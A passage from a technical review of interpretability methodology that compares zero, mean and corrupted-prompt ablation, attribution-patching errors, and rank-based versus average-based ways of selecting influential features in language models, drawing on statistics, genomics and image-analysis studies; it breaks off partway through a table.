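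The choice between replacing a feature's activation with zero and replacing it with its mean matters more when the mean is farther from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for a range of grammatical phenomena in seven models, once with zeros and once with means. In five models, the drops in accuracy from the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. Mean activations in those models were tiny, so the two replacement values were almost the same. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and only 0.541 for GPT-2, which is used in many ablation experiments and often has mean activations far from zero.

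Even in GPT-2, the methods can agree on the top feature. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and ablated each on 500 pairs of factual prompts. The first layer's MLP had the largest effect whether the ablation set its activation to zero, to its mean or to its value on another prompt, though the size of the effects differed. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation.

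In the edge sets from Méloux and colleagues, the effect of changing the replacement activations varied by task. For Llama Instruct on subject–verb agreement, using activations from a corrupted prompt gave 25 edges, and using mean activations gave 24 of those. On Greater-Than, the 16 edges from corrupted prompts were all among the 28 from means. But on the name task, corrupted prompts gave seven edges and a separate mean for each position in the prompt gave six, with only two in common.

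For sparse autoencoder latents, the choice between zero and mean ablation also affects the middle of the ranking. Under zero ablation, inactive latents all tie at zero. Mean ablation activates each of them slightly, which breaks the ties and gives them small scores even though they were inactive on that prompt.

### The token position

A latent is usually active on many tokens, so ablating it at a single token requires choosing which one. The common choice is the token where the latent is most active. Noël points out that this makes the measurement location depend on the autoencoder, since a slightly different autoencoder will have its strongest activation at another token.

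Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, so that a given latent should represent roughly the same thing in all six, and varied one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. In 384 sequences of text, a pair of autoencoders yielded the same token for 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Random choice among the tokens where the latent was active would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so the agreement was low but above chance.

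These were small autoencoders, but the problem also appears in professionally trained ones. Noël matched similar latents across six autoencoders that Google released for one model. Pairs of autoencoders agreed on the token for 30% to 48% of their matched latents, and for 60.2% of the nearly identical ones.

Agreement fell as the evaluation text grew from 96 sequences to 384 and then 1,536. It dropped from 18.1% to 13.9% and then 10.0% in Gemma-2-2B, and from 13.6% to 11.3% and then 9.4% in Gemma-3-1B. Unlike an average, the location of a maximum doesn't have to stabilize with more data, because each new text adds tokens that could hold the maximum.

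Noël then measured all six autoencoders at the same tokens. Before this change, apparent differences between autoencoders in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B scores. Afterwards that share was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the common tokens. So most of the apparent differences came from measuring the latents at different tokens.

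For a researcher with only one autoencoder, variation between tokens matters more. Noël found that differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance in scores. If each latent is scored at only one token, the resulting list therefore depends heavily on which tokens the researcher used. The token's place in the text, the strength of the activation and its rank among the latent's activations together explained only 0.5% of these differences, so there is no simple way to adjust for them. Measuring each latent at several tokens is the obvious remedy.

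The evidence covers two models from one family. The comparison at common tokens also had to exclude latents that were not active at the same tokens in every autoencoder, which removed 45% of the latents in one model and 65% in the other. Noël found that the excluded latents depended more on position, so the full effect is probably larger.

Noël found that ablations also differ in strength, because zeroing a strongly active latent changes the model's activation more than zeroing a weak one. The typical change was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Rare latents in a trained autoencoder had about 0.68 times the raw effect of similarly rare latents in a random one, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change in the activation. Both differences were statistically significant. Raw scores are better for estimating how much a latent contributes in practice,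 while scores per unit of change are better for estimating how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction.

### Gradient approximation

Attribution patching estimates the effect of ablating a feature by multiplying the planned change in its activation by the gradient of the output. The estimate is exact only if the output is linear in the activation. It fails, for example, when a probability is saturated. Suppose that the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and a feature contributes 5 to its log-odds. Ablating the feature lowers the probability to 0.40, an effect of 0.59. But the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is only 0.0099 at 0.99, so the gradient estimate is about 0.05.

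Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from in general. If a is the intact activation, δ the change and M the output measure, then the true change in output and its estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)  and  Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

The leading term in the difference between a first-order estimate and the actual ablation effect is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change made by the ablation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output M. This term measures how much the output curves along δ. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the feature. Curvature over the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

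Zhang and Wang turn this into a reliability score for each feature:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

R is the size of the missing term relative to the attribution patching estimate. If R is close to zero, the estimate is good. If R is 1, the missing term is as large as the estimate, so the true effect could be about double the estimate or close to zero. If R is above 1, the estimate can have the wrong sign, and attribution patching may list a suppressor as a supporter. Computing the missing term takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, so the suggested approach is to compute it only for features with a high R.

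These errors are mostly systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared estimated and exact effects for every attention head in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the logit difference on three tasks. After averaging over 100 prompts, the absolute value of the mean error was 81% to 96% of the mean absolute error, so between 90% and 98% of the total error lay in one direction. A head's error also tended to recur from prompt to prompt, and using more prompts can't remove an error that recurs.

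The average error in a head's estimated effect can be learned from exact measurements. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 such measurements on 50 other prompts, calculated the average error for each head they had measured, and added it to that head's estimated average effect. On factual completion, this reduced the mean absolute error by 75% to 79%, although they had measured only 13% to 18% of the heads. On the name task in Qwen2.5, it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had chosen which heads to measure by the size of the estimates, and those measurements were not typical. On subject–verb agreement, they could not establish a gain.

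Recall is the share of the ten heads with the largest absolute effects that appear in the estimated top ten. The correction was not shown to improve recall of the largest average effects, even where it removed three quarters of the mean absolute error. That error counts all 784 or 1,152 heads equally, and most of them are far from the top ten. A correction that greatly improves the scores may therefore not help someone who only needs to select the top heads.

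A simpler version of the method works on a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured 64 randomly chosen MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B and added the median error to every unchecked estimate. This reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure exactly the neurons with the largest estimates. Both methods had nearly perfect recall. Adding the same number to all the unchecked estimates keeps their signed order but can change their order by absolute value, so it could in principle alter the top ten.

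### Sampled answers

Some studies ablate a feature, let the model write an answer and check whether the answer changed. Rounding matters much more here than in a single forward pass, because one different token changes everything the model writes after it. Khatri had the models always choose the most likely token, without random sampling. In bfloat16, changing the batch size still changed the first token for 2.1% of texts, and 25% of texts had diverged by the twentieth token. In 32-bit precision, no text diverged.

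Random sampling adds far more noise. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the features are parts of a prompt, and each score is the fraction of five sampled answers that change when a part is removed. A score can therefore only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In one arithmetic problem, removing an instruction about units changed all five answers, removing the quantities changed one, and removing an instruction to report a smaller number changed none.

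If removing a feature changes 20% of answers, a set of five sampled answers will show no change 33% of the time. Five samples can therefore identify a dominant feature but can't reliably order weak ones. Ties are also common because only six scores are possible. Measuring the probability of a fixed answer avoids these problems where the study allows it.

### What each error does to ranks and averages

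These sources of error matter in different ways depending on whether the researcher selects by rank or by magnitude. Write Xᵢⱼ for the score that an exact measurement of feature i on prompt j would give, and Yᵢⱼ for the score that the researcher records:

Yᵢⱼ = cⱼXᵢⱼ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here cⱼ is a positive scale factor for the prompt, aⱼ is an offset that all features on the prompt share, and eᵢⱼ is independent noise in a single score.

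Independent noise affects both ranks and magnitudes. If two features' true effects differ by 0.01 on every prompt and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores will put the features in the wrong order on about 36% of prompts. Ranking can't correct these errors because the ranks come from the same noisy scores. Averaging over more prompts helps both methods.

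A shared offset moves every feature's score by the same amount, so it preserves the signed order, both within a prompt and in the averages. It does change the scores' sizes, and it can change their signs and any ranking by absolute value. For example, if four features have true effects of 0.30, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.25, an offset of −0.05 gives recorded scores of 0.25, −0.03, −0.06 and −0.30. The second feature now looks like a suppressor, and the strongest suppressor has a larger absolute score than the strongest supporter. Méloux and colleagues select edges by absolute score, so an offset could change which edges they select.

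If the scale of ablation effects varies from prompt to prompt, the ranks within each prompt stay the same, but prompts with a larger scale count more in an average of raw effects, which can reverse the order of two features. Differences in starting probability rescale small probability changes in roughly this way.

The formula leaves out errors that recur on every prompt for a particular feature, such as a head's gradient error or the error from measuring a latent at one unrepresentative token. These errors affect both ranks and averages, and using more prompts doesn't reduce them.

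| Error | Example | Order within a prompt | Average scores | Do more prompts help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Few sampled answers per ablation | Changes | Change | Yes |
| Shared offset | Rounding error in the intact run | Same | Sizes change, signs may change, signed order stays the same | Only if the offsets cancel out |
| Scale that varies by prompt | Different starting probabilities | Same | Change, including their order | No |
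| Recurring error in one feature | Gradient error of a particular head | Changes | Change | No |

Real errors can mix these types. The attribution-patching errors in Zhang and colleagues mostly share a sign but differ in size. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. These errors are partly a shared offset and partly a recurring error in a few components, and the recurring part can reorder a list. An offset also can't be shared by every latent in a sparse autoencoder, because inactive latents score zero under both zero ablation and attribution patching. A negative offset would shift only the active latents, and could push weak supporters below thousands of inactive ones in the ranking.

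A researcher can see which errors dominate by measuring a few dozen features exactly on two or three prompts and plotting the exact scores against the estimates. A shared offset moves all the points by the same amount, a change of scale alters the slope, and independent noise scatters the points around the line. An error is recurring if the same feature is off by a similar amount on every prompt. The measured features need to be a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues calculated their shift from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the remaining errors worse in eight of nine tests.

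## When ranking within each prompt selects better

Ranking within each prompt discards the sizes of the effects, but it protects against offsets, differences in scale and the occasional wildly wrong score. Statistical theory and some experiments from genomics and image analysis give a fair idea of when that protection outweighs the lost information.

### Ways of combining ranks

Suppose a researcher scores k features on n prompts. Write Rᵢⱼ for the rank of feature i on prompt j, counting from 1 for the most positive score. There are four common ways to combine a feature's ranks:

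- mean rank: R̄ᵢ = (Rᵢ₁ + Rᵢ₂ + … + Rᵢₙ) / n
- median rank: the middle value of Rᵢ₁, Rᵢ₂, …, Rᵢₙ
- rank product: RPᵢ = (Rᵢ₁ × Rᵢ₂ × … × Rᵢₙ)^(1/n)
- top-m frequency: Fᵢ = (number of prompts on which Rᵢⱼ ≤ m) / n

Ordering features by mean rank gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. Colombelli, Kowalski and Recamonde-Mendoza (2021) describe its use for selecting genes in *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery*. In each ranking, a gene gets one point for every gene below it, and its final score is its average across rankings. Similarly, a feature with rank Rᵢⱼ on a prompt gets k − Rᵢⱼ points, so its average is k − R̄ᵢ.

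The mean rank can also be written in terms of pairwise comparisons, an identity that *Detection coherence of tests* (2026) uses to analyse rank tests. A feature's rank on a prompt is one plus the number of features that outscore it there. Its mean rank is therefore one plus the sum, over all other features, of the share of prompts on which each outscores it. The mean rank thus estimates how often other features outscore this one, regardless of the margin.

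The rank product is the geometric mean of the ranks, so moving from 2nd to 1st counts as much as moving from 2,000th to 1,000th. It distinguishes finely between features near the top and hardly at all between those near the bottom. *RankProd* (Hong, Breitling and colleagues, 2006) therefore runs it twice when comparing gene activity under two conditions, once for genes that became more active and once, with the conditions swapped, for genes that became less active. A researcher using it on ablation scores would likewise need one ranking starting from the most positive score and another starting from the most negative. Mean and median ranks don't need a second pass because reversing the rankings only reverses the final list.

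### One extreme score

In an invented example with three features and five prompts, feature A scores 3 on every prompt, feature B scores 2 on four prompts and 17 on the fifth, and feature C always scores 1. A ranks first on four prompts and second on the fifth, while B ranks second on those four and first on the fifth.

| Method | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 5 | 1 | B |
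| Mean rank | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 | A |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Rank product | 1.15 | 1.74 | 3 | A |
| Top-1 frequency | 80% | 20% | 0% | A |
| Median score | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Trimmed mean (without each feature's highest and lowest score) | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Average after standardising each prompt | 0.87 | 0.28 | −1.15 | A |

B has the highest average because of its score on the fifth prompt, where any value above 7 would have been enough. Changing all the scores on one prompt can move an average by any amount, but a mean rank by at most (k − 1)/n, which is 0.4 here.

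Ranking makes the right choice only if the 17 is an artefact, such as one caused by a malformed prompt, rather than a real effect on a fifth of all prompts. A difference in scale between prompts could not produce these numbers by itself, because it would also have multiplied A's fifth score.

The extreme score also affects significance tests. Analysis of variance, the standard test for whether several averages differ, compares the variation between the features' averages with the variation left over after allowing for features and prompts. Here the score of 17 inflates the leftover variation so much that the test finds nothing (F = 1.33, p = 0.32). The Friedman test uses mean ranks instead. Its statistic is

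Q = [12n / (k(k + 1))] × sum over features of (R̄ᵢ − (k + 1)/2)²

where (k + 1)/2 is the mean rank that every feature would have on average if they all had the same distribution of scores. With mean ranks of 1.2, 1.8 and 3, Q is 8.4, which gives p = 0.015. That only shows that the three features differ somewhere, and most of the evidence is that C always comes last. The p-value also relies on an approximation that is rough for five prompts. *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures* (2025) proposes a more accurate one.

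### Ranking one feature's scores across prompts

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses ranks, but it ranks a single feature's scores across prompts. The researcher ranks the n scores from smallest to largest absolute value, then adds up the ranks of the positive scores. If the feature has no effect and its scores are symmetric around zero, the positive and negative scores should have similar rank totals.

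For A, B and C, all five scores are positive, so each feature gets the largest possible total in the Wilcoxon test, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The test gives the same evidence that each one supports the output (a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, ignoring ties), but it can't put them in order. It also compares the sizes of scores from different prompts, so differences in scale between prompts affect the result. The test is useful for checking whether a selected feature has a consistent sign, but selecting the feature requires comparing it with the others.

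### What ranking costs under different kinds of noise

Statisticians compare two tests by their relative efficiency. If a test has an efficiency of 0.8 relative to another, it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many prompts to detect the same small difference. With many prompts, the efficiency of the Friedman test relative to analysis of variance is

E = [12k / (k + 1)] × σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²

where f is the probability density of the noise in a single score and σ is its standard deviation. For normal noise, the integral is 1/(2σ√π), which gives

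E = (3/π) × k/(k + 1)

The first factor, about 0.955, accounts for the loss from replacing normally distributed scores with ranks. The second accounts for the fact that ranks carry less information when there are few features. With two features, a rank shows only which one scored higher. The table applies the general formula to other kinds of noise.

| Noise | 2 features | 5 features | 1,000 features |
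|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no tails) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (very heavy tails) | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| Exponential (one long tail) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

With 1,000 features, ranking requires about 5% more prompts than averaging when the noise is normal, but a third fewer when it is Laplace. Ranking does better with heavy tails because extreme scores greatly increase σ, which measures how much the averages vary, while a rank always stays between 1 and k.

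The possible loss from ranking is also limited. Whatever the shape of the noise, E is at least 0.864 × k/(k + 1), so with a long list of features the Friedman test needs at most about 16% more prompts. By this measure, ranking is a low-risk choice for a researcher who has many features and doesn't know how heavy the tails of the noise are.

Ranking within each prompt, as the Friedman test does, is a poor choice for comparing a handful of features. O'Gorman (2001), in *A comparison of the F-test, Friedman's test, and several aligned rank tests*, simulated nine kinds of noise and found that the Friedman test had low power compared with aligned rank tests when there were six treatments or fewer. An aligned rank test subtracts each prompt's average from its scores and then ranks the scores from all the prompts together, so it can use comparisons between prompts. *Asymptotic relative efficiencies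 of the rank transformation procedure* compares a simpler version, which skips the subtraction, with the Friedman test and analysis of variance. Neither version removes differences in scale, so scores from a prompt with large effects get both the highest and the lowest ranks.

The efficiency formula assumes that features differ only in their true effects and all have the same noise. Ablation scores probably often violate this assumption, since features with large effects can vary more from prompt to prompt. The formula also applies to detecting small differences, while a researcher selecting features wants to find the few largest effects. It is more useful for judging which kinds of noise favour ranks than for predicting how many prompts a study will need.

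*Detection coherence of tests* describes a case of unequal noise, in which three treatments have the same centre but different spreads. Their expected mean ranks are equal, so the Friedman test can't tell them apart however much data there is. This is mostly an advantage when selecting features. If a feature's effect is enormous on every prompt but equally likely to be positive or negative, its true effect is zero. Its average over five prompts will nearly always be among the highest or lowest in the list, but it will rank first on all five prompts, or last on all five, only one time in sixteen.

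### Few prompts and long lists

Flukes do the most harm to selection by average score when there are few prompts and many features. Suppose that feature A always scores 3, and that 1,000 uninfluential features score close to zero but have a 1% chance of a fluke score of 20 on each prompt. Over five prompts, a single fluke gives an uninfluential feature an average of about 4. About 49 of the 1,000 will have at least one fluke and so rank above A.

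The problem disappears quickly with more data. Over 10 prompts, a feature needs two flukes to pass A, and about four features will have them. Over 20 prompts, it needs four, and there is only about a 4% chance that any feature will have that many.

Five prompts are enough for mean rank to select A. About ten features have flukes on a typical prompt, so A ranks around 11th on each. An uninfluential feature with one fluke ranks in the top ten on that prompt but around 500th on the other four, so its mean rank is about 400.

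Mean ranks exclude useless features much more reliably than they retain important ones. A useless feature reaches the top of the list only if it ranks high by chance on nearly every prompt, but an important feature can drop out because it ranks low on just one. With five prompts and 10,000 features, a single prompt can change a feature's mean rank by up to 2,000 places.

This matters for sparse autoencoders because most latents are inactive on any given prompt. If a dictionary has 10,000 latents and 300 are active on each prompt, half supporting the answer and half suppressing it, then under zero ablation the 9,700 inactive latents tie for places 151 to 9,850, and each gets the average rank of 5,000.5. A latent with a barely positive effect ranks about 150th and an inactive one about 5,000th, although neither has any practical influence on the answer.

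Consider three latents and five prompts. P ranks 5th on four prompts and is inactive on the other. Q ranks 110th on all five. S ranks 1st on one prompt and 150th on the other four.

| Latent | Mean rank | Median rank | Rank product | Top-100 frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,004.1 | 5 | 19.9 | 80% |
| Q | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| S | 120.2 | 150 | 55.1 | 20% |

The mean rank puts P last, far behind two latents that are usually close to useless. The other three methods put it first. P would also do well under an average of raw scores, because a zero on one of five prompts removes only a fifth of the total. The rank product places S ahead of Q because S ranks first on one prompt, even though Q outranks S on the other four. If that first place is a fluke, the rank product has allowed some noise to affect the selection, which ranking is meant to prevent.

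Robust rank aggregation, a method from genomics, is designed to tolerate a few bad rankings. *A Meta-Analysis Based Method for Prioritizing Candidate Genes* describes the procedure. The researcher divides each rank by the number of features to get a fraction between 0 and 1, then sorts each feature's n fractions, one from each ranking, from smallest to largest. If the rankings were random, the r-th smallest fraction would follow a beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. Comparing each fraction with its distribution gives a p-value, and the feature's score is the smallest of its p-values.

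P's smallest p-value comes from its fourth fraction. This p-value, about 3 × 10⁻¹³, is the chance that a random feature would rank 5th or better out of 10,000 on at least four of the five prompts. The prompt on which P was inactive doesn't affect this score. Q gets 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and S gets 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the order is P, Q, S.

These p-values are better for sorting features than for deciding how many have real effects. *Multiple-platform data integration method* points out that rankings can be random either because no feature matters or because all of them matter equally. If many features have similar effects, their ranks look random and the method has little power to find any of them. Its error rate is also correct only if every feature is ranked at random, an assumption that is clearly false once some features have strong effects.

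### Alternatives that keep the magnitudes

In the example with A, B and C, a median or trimmed mean of the raw scores also selects A. Both still select A with 1,000 uninfluential features, since a feature with one fluke among its five scores has a median close to zero. When flukes are the only problem, these robust averages are usually better than ranks because they keep the unit and sign of the effect.

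Under normal noise, a median needs about 57% more prompts than an average to be equally precise, while mean ranks over many features need about 5% more. A trimmed mean that drops only a few scores loses much less precision than a median. The median is also zero for any latent that is inactive on more than half of the prompts.

Robust averages don't correct for differences in scale between prompts. Suppose that feature G scores 2, 4, 6, 60 and 3 on five prompts and feature H scores 1, 3, 5, 50 and 40, and that the researcher's measurement method made every effect on the last two prompts ten times too large. H has the higher average (19.8 against 15), the higher median (5 against 4) and the higher trimmed mean (16 against 4.3). Dividing the last two scores by ten puts G's average slightly ahead, at 3.66 against 3.60. Mean ranks favor G without this correction, because G scores higher on four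 of the five prompts.

Trimming fails here because it removes only one score at each end, but two prompts have inflated scores. A researcher who knew each prompt's scale could divide its scores by it. Usually the scale has to be estimated from the scores themselves, as per-prompt normalisation does.

One version standardises each prompt's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which puts all prompts on the same scale. This selects A in the example, but partly because there are only three features. Among k features, no standardised score can be larger than √(k − 1). For three features that limit is 1.41, and B's extreme score becomes 1.405. With 10,000 features the limit is 100, so one fluke can still dominate an average over a few prompts.

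Subtracting the average can also change the meaning of a score. Feature C always scored +1, but its standardised average is −1.15, which makes it look like a suppressor. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn about such sign changes in *NormEnsembleXAI*, a paper on combining different explanations of an image classifier's answer. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average avoids them.

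Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined twelve explanation methods and compared several kinds of normalisation. Averaging after ordinary standardisation did reasonably well on all their measures. They also tried subtracting the median and dividing by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores), which should resist outliers. This made the combined explanations much more sensitive to small changes in the image, with an average sensitivity of 1.064 compared with 0.325 for ordinary standardisation. They attribute this to medians and interquartile ranges not changing smoothly. For sparse autoencoders, the method fails outright when most latents score exactly zero, because the interquartile range is then zero and can't be used as a divisor.

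A better output scale may make ranking within each prompt unnecessary. If effect sizes differ between prompts mainly because the model is nearly certain on some of them, measuring effects by logit difference instead of probability removes much of the disparity, and the average effect still has a clear meaning. This won't remove flukes, and it won't help if the logits themselves respond more strongly on some prompts. Ranks have the clearest advantage when the data contain both flukes and differences in scale that the researcher can't correct by changing the measurement. If only one of these problems is present, the researcher can usually address it with a method that keeps more information.

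### Evidence from genomics and image analysis

The following comparisons scored genes or image-analysis programs, not parts of a language model. Ablation scores for sparse-autoencoder latents contain far more exact zeros, so the results may not apply to them. A researcher who has scored several hundred prompts can test the methods more directly by using each one to select features from random sets of five prompts. The researcher can then count how many of the selected features are among those with the largest average scores over all the other prompts.

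Genomics has a similar selection problem. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, often in only a few samples, and the researcher wants the genes whose activity differs most between two groups. Measurements from different laboratories tend to be on different scales, even with the same equipment. Hong and colleagues present rank products partly as a way around this, since ranking within each comparison avoids having to put the datasets on a common scale. They combined data from two laboratories that had treated plants with the same hormone at different concentrations and durations, and found many more affected genes than in either dataset alone. Any sensible method would get part of that gain from the extra data.

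Hong and colleagues decide how low a rank product must be to count as evidence by shuffling the gene labels within each array many times and recomputing the products. One could do the same for ablation scores by shuffling the features within each prompt. Rank products and robust rank aggregation are both still in use, for example in *MetaOmixTools*, a recent set of web tools for combining genomic studies.

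In *Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists*, Jeffery, Higgins and Culhane (2006) compared rank products with nine other methods on nine microarray datasets. They judged each list of genes by how well a classifier trained on those genes could distinguish the two groups in new samples. The method closest to averaging raw effects was fold change, which compares a gene's typical activity between the two groups.

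With five samples per group, rank products performed best overall. They were the best method on only two of the nine datasets, but they did consistently well, while most other methods did well on some datasets and poorly on others. With large samples, rank products still beat fold change but did worse than most of the other methods. The choice of method also mattered more with small samples. About 22% of the top 100 genes were common to all ten lists with the full datasets, but less than 9% were with five samples per group.

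This supports using ranks when there are few prompts, with two qualifications. On the two noisiest datasets, fold change also did well, so ranking alone doesn't explain the success of rank products there. And with five samples per group, the second-best method was the empirical Bayes t-statistic, which keeps magnitudes. It divides each gene's difference by an estimate of that gene's noise, and uses data from the other genes to make the estimate more reliable. Jeffery and colleagues found it the most dependable method across all sample sizes. So a researcher who rejects plain averages because of noise may not have to give up magnitudes.

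Medical image analysis contests provide evidence against ranking within each prompt before combining results. In a typical contest, several programs process the same images, so the programs correspond to features and the images to prompts. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reanalysed 56 contest tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline structures in images. For each task they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the images and counted how often the original winner won again. The winner kept its place significantly more often when they averaged the scores and ranked the averages than when they ranked the programs on each image and then combined the ranks. Using averages also gave more stable results than using medians.

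The efficiency formula suggests why, since ranks lose the most information when there are few items to rank, and some of these tasks had as few as three programs. The scores in this comparison were Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between two outlines and always lie between 0 and 1, so one unusual image couldn't dominate an average as the score of 17 did. Stability is also a limited test, because the wrong program can win very stably if a few odd images consistently favour it.

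The most direct comparison of mean ranks with averaged magnitudes found almost no difference, although it combined scores across fitted models instead of prompts. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 simple classifiers (logistic regressions) to distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail randomly split the data into training and test sets 100 times and, for each split, trained 100 classifiers that differed only in the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Bensmail then scored each gene in each classifier with two standard explanation methods, SHAP and LIME.

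Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each combined the scores from 100 classifiers and reported the top 50 genes. In three versions, the simulated researchers divided each classifier's scores by a measure of their overall size before averaging: the square root of the sum of squares, the sum of absolute values, or the largest absolute value. In a fourth version, they ranked the genes within each classifier and averaged the ranks. For each reported list, Bensmail found the classifier whose own top 50 genes best matched it. The median regularisation setting of these classifiers was the same in all four versions and with both explanation methods.

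The lists could still have differed in individual genes, and the correct genes are unknown. But the result makes sense if putting the classifiers on a common scale had already given the first three versions the main advantage of ranks. The scores were also spread over hundreds of genes in every classifier, so ranks probably had few extreme values to cap. Ablation scores are often much more concentrated, which gives extreme values more influence.

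Bensmail also compared top-50 frequency with averaging, using lists of equal length. The table shows the results for LIME. "Distinctive genes recovered" refers to 11 genes that were reliably important only in the most strongly regularised classifiers, and "best match" means the largest share of the list that appeared in any single classifier's top 50.

| Frequency needed for selection | Genes in list | Distinctive genes recovered, frequency | Distinctive genes recovered, averaging | Best match, frequency | Best match, averaging |
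|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56 | 46% | 36% | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| 70% | 24 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the 30% threshold, frequency did slightly better in both respects, recovering about five of the 11 distinctive genes instead of four. The results with SHAP were similar. At 70%, the methods did about equally well because both kept mainly the genes that were important in nearly every classifier.

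A high threshold can also exclude almost every feature. Bensmail reconstructed a published search for genes that predict resistance to radiation and repeated the training on 20 different samples of the patients. Any two of the resulting models shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Requiring a gene to appear in 70% of the top-50 lists left four genes out of 22,835, and requiring 90% usually left none. An empty list could mean that no gene is reliably important, or only that the threshold is too strict for rankings that vary so much.

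## What ranking throws away

A feature's rank records only how many features scored higher on the same prompt. One extreme score therefore can't dominate a mean rank, but some questions can be answered only from the raw scores.

### Gaps, signs and totals

Suppose three features have effects of 0.30, 0.020 and 0.019. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, evenly spaced, although the largest effect is fifteen times the next one and the two small effects are nearly equal. A researcher looking at the raw effects would probably study only the 0.30 feature, but the ranks alone give no reason to stop there rather than anywhere else.

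Averaging ranks over many prompts recovers some of the lost information about magnitude. If each score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the two weak features swap places on about 47% of prompts. Their mean ranks are about 2.47 and 2.53, which correctly suggests a near tie. But the strongest feature gets a mean rank of 1.00 whether its true effect is 0.30 or 0.07, because it comes first on nearly every prompt either way.

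Ranks also lose the zero point, so a low rank could mean either that a feature suppresses the output or that it has little effect. Effects of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.001 have the same ranks as effects of 0.30, 0.02 and −0.25. One fix is to add an imaginary feature that scores zero on every prompt and rank it with the rest. Any feature ranked below it on a prompt suppresses the output there. Under zero ablation, the inactive latents of a sparse autoencoder already mark the zero point, because ablating them has no effect. In the earlier dictionary of 10,000 latents, the inactive ones share places 151 to 9,850 on each prompt, and any latent below them is a suppressor.

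This works for a single prompt but not for mean ranks. A latent that ranks 1st on one prompt with a score of 0.30 and 9,900th on another with a score of −0.01 has a mean rank of 4,950.5, almost the same as the 5,000.5 of a latent that is never active. Their average scores, 0.145 and 0, are clearly different.

Finally, ranks can't show what share of the total effect a feature accounts for. The top feature accounts for 88% of the total when the effects are 0.30, 0.020 and 0.019, but only 34% when they are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, even though the ranks are identical. Raw scores can also give misleading shares, because supporters and suppressors cancel in the total. With effects of 0.30, 0.02 and −0.25, the top feature's share is 429%. It is better to total supporters and suppressors separately, though when features interact, the effects of single ablations may still not sum to the effect of ablating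 the features together.

### Rare but decisive effects

In the earlier example with five prompts, feature A scored 3 on every prompt, while feature B scored 2 on four prompts and 17 on the fifth, and ranking selected A. Suppose the 17 is a real effect, because the fifth prompt is the only one that asks for a translation and the model relies mainly on B to translate. If a fifth of all prompts ask for translations, B's true average effect is 5 and A's is 3, but A still has the better mean rank.

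The five scores aren't enough to tell which reading is right, but ten more translation prompts probably would be. If B scores about 17 on most of them, the effect is real. The researcher can then rank features separately for each kind of prompt, which puts B first for translation and A first for everything else.

Concentrated effects are probably common among sparse autoencoder latents. The gradient estimate of a latent's effect at a token is the latent's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance. Suppose a latent is active on one prompt in five, with a strength of 10, and the output's sensitivity to it is 1.7 on that prompt and zero on the others. The product of the averages is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68, but the average effect is 3.4, so four fifths of it comes from the covariance. Guo and colleagues found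 that the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the latents they examined. A mean rank would place the latent in this example low, because it is inactive on four prompts out of five.

### The order depends on which features are listed

A feature's average score depends only on its own scores, but its mean rank also depends on every other feature in the list. Adding features can therefore reverse the order, by mean rank, of two that were already there. In the invented example below, A outscores B on two of three prompts.

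| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average score | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
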